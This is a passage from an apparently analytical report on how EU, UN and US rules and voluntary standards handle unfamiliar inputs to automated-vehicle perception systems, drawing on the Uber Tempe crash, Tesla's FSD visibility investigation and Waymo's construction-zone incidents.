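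The 2026 amendment did not change this basic arrangement. The European Union set a deadline for writing equivalent requirements into machinery law but set none for vehicle law. The new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of whether the AI in a Section B product meets Articles 8 to 15, under a plan agreed between the maker and the authority. A vehicle maker could therefore volunteer to test its system against Article 15.

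Article 109 has applied since 27 July 2026. The Commission last amended its rules for driverless vehicles in March 2026, and the recitals of that amendment do not mention the AI Act. The next revision will show how much the duty affects those rules.

### Vehicles the EU can approve

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets binding requirements for the automated driving systems of vehicles that can drive without human supervision. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area (such as robotaxis), vehicles that travel a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

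Most of these vehicles can reach the market only in small numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the March amendment, describes a small-series scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The amendment adds technical requirements for valet parking so that the European Commission can lift the limit there first. Valet parking is a sensible place to start because a car that encounters something unfamiliar at 10 km/h can stop within about a metre, even with moderate braking.

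### An overturned lorry in clear weather

Suppose a driverless van carries parcels between two depots along a motorway at 110 km/h. On a dry, bright afternoon, a lorry has overturned and lies across every lane with its underside towards the van. The van's perception model was trained on thousands of images of lorries, nearly all upright, so the axles and chassis look like nothing in its training data. This is covariate shift, because "lorry" is one of the model's classes and still the correct label. The model classifies the lorry as part of a bridge, so the van keeps going.

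The manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD), and the system must recognise the ODD's limits. The European Commission lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area as ODD conditions. The system must detect when a condition no longer holds, anticipate leaving the ODD, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary. Every condition holds on this afternoon, so these clauses do not require the van to stop. None of the listed conditions concerns how closely a scene resembles the training data.

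A manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by declaring an ODD that excludes blocked roads. The authority disregards any listed test scenario that falls outside the ODD, so the exclusion could remove the relevant test, even though the system would still have to detect a blocked road to determine that it had left the ODD. An authority should refuse such a declaration for a motorway vehicle, because crashes are a normal part of motorway traffic.

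### The duty to detect the lorry

Point 1.2 of Annex II fits this case best. Within its ODD, the system must "detect and respond appropriately to objects and events" relevant to driving. The examples include road accidents and obstacles such as debris and lost cargo. An overturned lorry is a road accident, so a van that fails to detect it breaches this clause, however unusual the lorry looks.

Point 2.1.1 also requires the system to detect the risk of collision with a suddenly appearing obstacle and to brake or steer to avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions". A manufacturer's argument that a collision was not foreseeable would be weak here because the regulation itself mentions accidents.

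Neither clause requires the system to recognise that the lorry is unfamiliar. A van can comply without an OOD detector if, for example, its lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) detects something solid across the road and its software brakes for any large solid object. This freedom is reasonable because stopping protects the people in danger, however the van does it. It also means that a manufacturer does not have to measure how often its system fails to flag unfamiliar inputs.

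The regulation's clauses on failures come closer to requiring self-assessment. The system must detect its own "malfunctioning behaviour" and evaluate its ability to perform the whole driving task. The European Commission defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure or any unintended behaviour relative to the design, which could include mistaking a lorry for a bridge. However, these clauses appear under the heading of failure scenarios, and the regulation elsewhere treats a missed detection as a hazard without a system fault. The clauses therefore seem more likely to cover only broken hardware or faulty software.

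Hazards that arise without a fault come under "operational safety". The manufacturer's hazard analysis must cover situations within the operational design domain (ODD) where the system creates unreasonable risk because of a "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", which accurately describes the van's mistake. This requires the manufacturer to analyse such mistakes beforehand, but not to give the van a way to detect them on the road. Even so, the Medical Device Regulation has nothing as explicit about a device that works as built but misinterprets its input.

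### Minimal risk manoeuvres and false alarms

A vehicle performing a minimal risk manoeuvre must stop in the safest possible place and signal its intention to other road users. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure. It may drive again only once its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

This manoeuvre suits a van entering fog better than one approaching a lorry. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a. From 110 km/h, this is about 117 metres at 4 m/s² and 78 metres at 6 m/s², plus the distance the van covers before braking. If the van recognises the lorry from 100 metres away, it needs an emergency manoeuvre, for which the regulation permits harder braking.

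A manufacturer could add an OOD detector that triggers a stop, but the regulation also discourages false alarms. Tests must confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for instance by blocking the lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object that it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

These limits are demanding for a detector that runs continuously. If it checked ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, and every flag stopped the van, the van would stop needlessly about once every three hours. A more practical design would require several flags in a row, or use a flag to slow the van while other sensors checked the road ahead, but the van would then take longer and travel farther before stopping.

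### Whether a test would reveal the failure

The regulation is most exact about ordinary traffic. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the difference in speed, β is the maximum deceleration, ρ is the time the system needs to start braking, and τ is the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. An engineer can turn this into a test with a clear pass or fail.

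The rules for blocked roads are less detailed. The type-approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests that fit the system's operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission lists the test obstacles as a stationary car, a stationary motorcycle, a pedestrian, "a target representing a blocked lane", and objects such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle. In another test, the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal an obstacle. The system must avoid a collision at speeds up to its specified maximum.

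These tests might not reveal the van's failure, because the regulation does not specify what the target blocking the lane should look like. If the test team uses barriers or an upright lorry, the van could pass and still drive into an overturned lorry. The authority must also check some scenarios that are critical for detection, such as an "object difficult to detect", and it may request additional tests within the ODD. It could therefore test with an overturned lorry, but it does not have to.

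Even a careful authority can test a system with only a few kinds of object. If the system would miss one in 20 of the kinds that can block a motorway, a test with five kinds chosen at random would reveal no failure 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The real chance of missing the problem is probably higher, because the manufacturer can read the list of test objects and train the system on them. Authorities could improve the test with little extra effort by choosing some of the objects themselves and keeping them secret until the test.

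The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions. It must also generate further scenarios from recorded data and expert knowledge, and the values it uses to describe critical scenarios should not be limited to those already in databases. This is good advice for finding unfamiliar inputs. But the regulation's table of sample objects and events, which includes animals, debris and shopping carts, does not include a vehicle lying on its side. The vehicles in the table only perform actions such as braking, stopping, turning and changing lanes.

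Simulation would let the manufacturer test the system on overturned lorries at hundreds of angles. The manufacturer must show that the simulator is valid for that scenario, which is difficult for a rare object because there are few real recordings to compare it with. A simulator that reproduces upright lorries accurately may still render their undersides poorly. Simulation also can't replace the minimum physical tests.

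### The audit and the fatality target

The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is the organisation and processes for managing safety from design to decommissioning. These processes must deal with new traffic scenarios and safety gaps that appear after registration. A certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if it finds major breaches that the manufacturer does not address immediately. The auditors must know the main ISO standards on vehicle safety.

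An audit can show that a manufacturer has people and procedures for finding rare hazards, but not that they have identified a particular hazard. The authority also assesses the safety argument, but only through spot checks, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life.

The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

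Test driving alone cannot prove before approval that a system meets this target. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. This would take 1,500 vans, each driving 12 hours a day, about four and a half years. A software update could make much of that evidence out of date.

The target is still useful because engineers can derive a maximum miss rate from it. Suppose a van encounters an overturned lorry once in a million hours, and each failure to detect one causes 0.5 deaths on average. A system that misses 20% of overturned lorries would reach the target through this hazard alone. To keep the hazard to a tenth of the target, the system could miss at most 2%. The regulation does not require this calculation, but an authority could reasonably request it.

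Even if the system's average results are good, the manufacturer must also show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that it does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles. An attentive driver would almost always see a lorry across the road on a clear afternoon, so the manufacturer could not excuse a system that misses it by pointing to excellent results in ordinary traffic. This requirement is the regulation's strongest protection in the lorry case, but it works only if the manufacturer or the authority has identified the scenario.

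### Reports after release

If an automated vehicle is in a collision and someone needs medical treatment, the manufacturer must notify the authorities and the European Commission without delay. It must report certain other problems within a month, including operation outside the operational design domain (ODD) and failures to reach a safe stop when necessary. It also submits an annual report with data aggregated per hour or kilometre.

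The regulation explicitly mentions unanticipated scenarios only in this part. If a manufacturer modifies its system to address a significant new safety issue that involves unreasonable risk, it must report this within a month and describe "any previously unanticipated scenarios". The granting authority shares the annual reports with other authorities, so a scenario that one manufacturer encounters, such as an overturned lorry, could become a test for another manufacturer's vehicle.

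Near misses are less likely to have this effect. The vehicle records events such as emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and detected collisions. If the lorry leaves one lane free and the van is in it, the van could pass without detecting any danger, so none of the required triggers would apply. The manufacturer would need to search its ordinary driving data to find the mistake.

### When a human is the fallback

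Two UN regulations cover systems in cars that still have a driver. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives on suitable roads, such as motorways, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. The European Commission treats this regulation as the rule for automated vehicles that are not fully automated, and uses its lane-change scenarios for driverless ones. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Amendments to both regulations were on the agenda for the UN's June 2026 session, according to the Council of the European Union.

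| Rule | Who watches the road | If the software does not detect the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | The driver, all the time | An attentive driver can still brake |
| UN Regulation 157 | The system | The driver gets no request and may be looking elsewhere |
| Regulation 2022/1426 | The system | The vehicle may have no driver at all |

Under Regulation 171, the driver is an independent check on how the system handles unfamiliar objects, because a person can recognise an overturned lorry without having seen one before. This check depends on the driver's attention, which tends to decline when a system works well for hours, so the regulation requires the system to monitor whether the driver remains engaged.

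Regulation 157 removes most of this protection. A request for the driver to take over helps only if the system detects early that something is wrong. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. At 110 km/h, a car covers 306 metres in that time, so a system that first detects the lorry at 150 metres must brake by itself. Regulation 157 requires it to perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent.

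A remote operator would do little to help the driverless van. The 2022 regulation allows an operator to request a minimal risk manoeuvre but not to drive the vehicle, and manufacturers do not have to include a remote operator in their design. An operator supervising many vans would also probably not be watching the right camera in the few seconds available.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval, numbered 185 in a late draft on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries, including those that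 rely on self-certification, can write into their own law. A UN official told Xinhua that the EU, the United States, China, Japan, Canada and the UK had endorsed the rules (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

The main requirement of the UNECE rules on automated driving systems is a safety case (also called an assurance case) showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must also have an auditable safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, record safety data and report critical and significant occurrences. The Global Technical Regulation requires virtual tests, track tests and tests on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Much of this resembles the EU's 2022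 regulation, but the safety case is more central in the UNECE rules.

A safety case for the whole driving task has to address unknown scenarios, because no manufacturer can list everything that might lie on a road. One form of evidence is the rate at which a fleet still meets new kinds of obstruction. The standard Good–Turing estimate of this rate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If a fleet has recorded 20,000 obstructions, and 40 kinds have appeared only once, the chance that the next obstruction is of a new kind is about 0.2%. This estimate assumes that future roads resemble those the fleet has already driven on. The manufacturer would also need separate evidence of what the vehicle does when it meets a new kind of obstruction.

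Guidance will partly determine how much such evidence authorities demand. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the UN working party was still restructuring a document on interpretation and evidence and planned to consider it in September 2026. If the guidance doesn't address unfamiliar objects, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same van. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules but regards them as a starting point that needs continued refinement.

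The EU can incorporate UN regulations into its type-approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025). If the UN rules were an alternative, the van's manufacturer could choose between a safety case and the EU's more detailed tests. It would be better to require the safety case and keep the obstacle tests, with an overturned vehicle among the targets.

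## United States oversight of automated vehicles after failures

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can challenge the certification afterwards. Tesla certified its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit of the certification that same day. NHTSA is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a vehicle.

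The federal standards do not yet test how well an automated system drives, so a manufacturer can certify a driverless car without giving any evidence about how it handles out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### What NHTSA can do after sale

NHTSA has learned of many failures through its Standing General Order, in place since 2021. The order requires certain makers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road. NHTSA looks for patterns in these reports that may indicate a safety defect. The current version of the order, in effect since 16 June 2025, kept the same basic structure but significantly eased some reporting duties, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In May 2026 the agency applied to keep collecting the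 reports for another three years, with some changes (NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*).

The order covers crashes, so it may not apply when a robotaxi drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. Such near misses may be the best early evidence that vehicles handle unfamiliar scenes poorly, since they are probably more common than crashes.

If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation and upgrade it to an engineering analysis. At either stage it can demand documents and data from the maker. A maker that refuses to answer, or answers late or incompletely, can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If the vehicle has a safety defect, the maker must recall and repair it.

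The duty to recall is binding and doesn't depend on a specific rule about OOD inputs. Zoox recalled its robotaxis because they might not detect heavy smoke, although no federal standard mentions smoke. The weakness of relying on recalls is that something usually has to go wrong first.

### No federal duty to make a safety case

The federal government is trying to get more automated vehicles on the road while writing its first rules on how they drive. In its national strategy of September 2026, it promises to cut red tape and introduce "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, had outlined the plan in July. The agency will first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" a vehicle needs,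 then develop tests for them. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

None of this yet requires manufacturers to submit a safety case. The UN rules of June 2026 do, but they will bind American manufacturers only if the government writes them into federal law. Congress could also create such a duty itself. A House bill introduced in May 2026 would renew federal road and transit programmes for five years, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the new transport bill, so any duties it may contain for automated vehicles are not yet law.

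### Permits in California

NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states regulate how people and companies operate them on public roads. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars and another to deploy them. The DMV can restrict either permit if the cars prove unsafe. California can therefore check a company before its cars operate, which the federal system does not do, and can stop one kind of driving within days.

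Other states have asked for much less. When Uber tested automated cars in Arizona in 2018, the state did not require an application for tests with a person in the car.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before impact.

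| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
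| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path from the usual behaviour of objects with the new label. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary.

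The software's design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted in Fortune (2019). This omission was serious, but the lost tracking history probably mattered more in this crash. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so a rule about where pedestrians may walk would not have applied to her. If it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted the crossing from her movement alone.

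The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car only began to slow down. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to prevent interference between its own radar and Volvo's. The human operator was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before impact.

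The NTSB does not describe the training data. A person pushing a bicycle at night may have been rare in it, and the system's unstable labels are consistent with that. But Uber was familiar with pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and operator training included dummies that simulated pedestrians. The car was also within its operational design domain (ODD), since the street was dry, lit and mapped, and Uber allowed night tests there at up to 45 mph. The main causes of the crash appear to have been the design of the planning and braking software and poor supervision of the operator.

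An OOD detector would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. The software already had a label for objects it couldn't identify, and it applied this label 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. The problem was the fallback, because the software treated an unknown object as if it would stay where it was. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres by braking within Uber's ordinary limits, with deceleration building up at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s².

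The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The NTSB later recommended that NHTSA make the voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory for companies testing automated cars and evaluate the submissions. It also urged Arizona to require companies to submit an application that includes a plan for managing risk. These recommendations covered general safety management, not detection of OOD inputs.

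Uber's own changes were more specific. One made the software allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, which addressed a single scenario. After two other changes, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and braked hard even if it could only make a collision less severe. These two could help with many kinds of unfamiliar object. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second wait, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

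### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that this software, which it calls the degradation detection system, is defective.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed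 more crashes of this kind. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The case is now an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Glare and fog can cause covariate shift, but they may not have been new to FSD. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" while driving, and Tesla's training data may contain many examples of them. Training also cannot solve the whole problem, because if the sun washes out part of an image, the pixels may hold no information about the car ahead. The record therefore suggests that the failures came from the limits of the sensors, made worse by a detector that failed to report them.

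NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July 2026, contains 24 detailed questions. It asks which visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise. For two versions of the detection software, it also asks for the threshold, the number of training and test examples showing fog, glare or dust, and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The agency can use the last four counts to calculate the software's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

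The agency also wants to know what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and whether those changes caused more misses. These are the right questions for almost any detector. The FDA, in its draft guidance, and the EU, in its rules for driverless vehicles, don't ask for false-alarm or miss rates.

The counts alone could overstate the software's performance, because a warning one second before a crash might count as a true positive even though a car at 70 mph covers 31 metres in that second. NHTSA therefore also asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. The form of the alert matters too, since the driver is the fallback. Tesla must explain why in 2024 it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

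In the letter, NHTSA also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla says that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". This claim covers OOD inputs in general, so the data that NHTSA requests on three visibility conditions could not prove it. A detector trained on labelled images of fog, glare and dust might not flag a condition that nobody had labelled.

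Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026 or face fines. This obligation is binding but only requires Tesla to supply information. NHTSA has not set a maximum miss rate, and a recall on the present grounds would concern poor visibility rather than unfamiliar inputs in general.

The investigation has also been slow. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla filed its report under the Standing General Order seven months later. Tesla began work on an update the next day. NHTSA sent its detailed questions two years after that. The agency believes Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of limitations in its internal data and labelling.

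### Waymo in construction zones

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" there (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no collision resulted.

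Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company had already suspended freeway driving once in 2026, when it also recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The new incidents suggest that the earlier remedy was incomplete.

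Waymo's 2025 recalls also concerned particular situations. In May, the company recalled the software of about 1,200 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December, it filed a recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. By 30 November 2026, it had issued two more recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops.

The public record does not show that unfamiliar inputs caused these failures. A thin chain may be hard for sensors to detect, which would be a sensing problem. A school bus with flashing lights is large, distinctive and common, so a car that passes one more likely has a fault in how it applies traffic rules. The police traffic break also looks like a planning problem, because patrol cars are familiar objects and the hard part is understanding what they are doing.

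Construction zones are the most likely case of unfamiliar input. Each cone looks ordinary, but crews can arrange cones in many ways, and a closure may contradict the lane markings and the car's map. A detector that scores each object separately would find nothing unusual. A detector that scores the whole scene might flag the closure, but it might also flag many harmless roadworks and cause needless stops, which are dangerous on a freeway. It is not clear from press accounts whether Waymo's software failed to detect the cones, misinterpreted the closure or chose a bad route through it.

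California responded by restricting where Waymo's cars may drive, which works even if nobody knows the cause of the failures. The restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the issues, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo can still use surface streets and says that freeway testing with trained specialists will continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This is sensible because the company can gather data on construction zones while a person acts as the fallback. The order covers a whole class of road, but the reported condition for lifting it concerns only the known incidents, not the detection of out-of-distribution inputs in general.

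### Fewer injuries overall

Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026. This is strong evidence that riders and other road users are safer overall, so a regulator could cause more injuries than it prevents if it took the cars off the road entirely because of a few rare failures.

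However, the comparison measures total injury risk, and rare inputs hardly affect the total. Suppose that human drivers would have had three injury crashes per million miles, or 810 over 270 million miles. A reduction of 82% leaves about 146. Now suppose that the cars meet a strange obstruction once in a million miles, mishandle it 10% of the time, and injure someone in a tenth of those cases. This would cause about three of the injury crashes. Eliminating them would raise the reduction only from 82% to about 82.3%, so nobody could tell from the overall figure whether the cars handle the obstruction well.

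If nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents, as Waymo says, they don't affect the comparison. A regulator concerned with unfamiliar inputs needs a separate record of how often such situations occur and how the cars handle them. EU rules come closer to this by requiring manufacturers to show, for each scenario, that their vehicles do not increase risk.

### Tests for known situations

NHTSA's planned competency tests would be fairly well suited to catching the kinds of failures seen at Uber, Tesla and Waymo. A test team can stage a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road, a stopped car in front of a low sun, or a freeway lane closed by cones. A requirement to detect out-of-distribution inputs would have been a less direct remedy, because the makers could have foreseen these ordinary situations and tested for them.

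Morrison wants the standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them. This suits self-certification, but makers could train their software for a published test, as they can for the EU's list of test obstacles. NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing the range of conditions, such as the spacing of cones and the angle of the sun, and drawing the test scenes at random. If a vehicle passed 59 random scenes without a failure, the agency could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 5% of scenes in that range. Makers would lose the certainty that Morrison wants, but a vehicle that fails one scene in 1,000 would still have about a 94% chance of passing.

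Random scenes would make the test harder to game, but they would cover only situations that NHTSA had thought to include. NHTSA might not have included heavy smoke over an unmarked fire scene before a Zoox car drove into it.

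## Building a safety argument around an input detector

A test shows how a system behaves in a situation someone thought to stage. To claim that a vehicle or medical device is also acceptably safe in other situations, a manufacturer needs an assurance case, which breaks a broad safety claim into narrower claims that someone can check and gives evidence for each. The UN's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles require such a case, but the methods for building one come mostly from voluntary standards.

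### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

Car makers use an older standard, ISO 26262, for hazards that come from faults, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. A pedestrian-detection model that fails to recognise a man carrying a mattress may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such failures, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO (2022) calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In one example, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input can be a triggering condition, though a model may also handle such an input well.

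*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* sorts driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. BSI's 2019 British edition of the standard's first version gives the developers' aim for each group. The 2022 edition keeps the same groups.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep or enlarge this group | Improve the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
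| **Unknown** | No action | Find as many as reasonable effort allows, then treat them as known |

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) classifies OOD inputs as unknown hazards and inputs from outside the operational design domain (ODD) as known ones. This division is too neat, because whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, not on whether engineers have thought of it. For example, an overturned lorry is a known scenario once an engineer has written it down, but it remains OOD until the model has trained on pictures of one.

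Developers usually reduce the unknown hazards by searching for them. A detector may also work on scenarios that nobody found. If it flags an object that was on no one's list and the car slows down safely, that scenario belongs in the bottom-left cell.

The developer must also decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO distinguishes an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X km, from a validation target, the test result used to support it, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. The developer chooses both X and Y. Under the 2019 version, a company could claim compliance by listing the standard's objectives and arguing that it had achieved them, so weak arguments were a greater concern than rule violations.

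### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It adds a life cycle for AI safety, a method for deriving a model's safety requirements, and guidance on data, testing and checks during operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should derive those requirements from, including a definition of the input space and any weaknesses that appear in operation. Defining the input space carefully gives developers a much better idea of what the detector should flag.

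The specification also covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A detector that uses machine learning therefore needs its own safety requirements and evidence, just like the model it protects. The August 2024 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* includes an annex section on OOD data and its mitigation, and another with a pattern for arguing that a trained model is safe. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but set no requirements.

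Neither states what miss rate is acceptable. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that the whole vehicle's risk target has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask the user to take over. Without such a breakdown, a developer can't judge whether a detector's miss rate is acceptable.

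More guidance may be coming. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Work on two supporting reports began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is mainly a way to assess a finished safety case, whereas ISO 21448 sets out a process for developers to follow and also covers driver assistance. UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then checks the case. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements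 taken in service that would show if a claim in the case is false. Like the ISO documents, it sets no acceptable level of risk. A developer can use the ISO process to produce evidence and UL 4600 to find gaps in the argument.

### A worked example: a driverless shuttle

Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles on city streets at up to 50 km/h. A model finds pedestrians in the camera images, and a detector scores how unfamiliar each image is. All figures in this example are invented.

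*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents the closest published parallel, a safety case for a model that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians. The case follows the SOTIF process and AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning components. According to Hodge and colleagues, its detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The network copies familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Neither this case nor the shuttle example covers deliberate attacks, which SOTIF also excludes.

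The shuttle company's argument has five claims.

1. The company has identified the unfamiliar inputs that matter on these streets.
2. The detector flags them.
3. The flag comes in time.
4. The shuttle's response to a flag is safe.
5. Monitoring finds the inputs that the detector missed.

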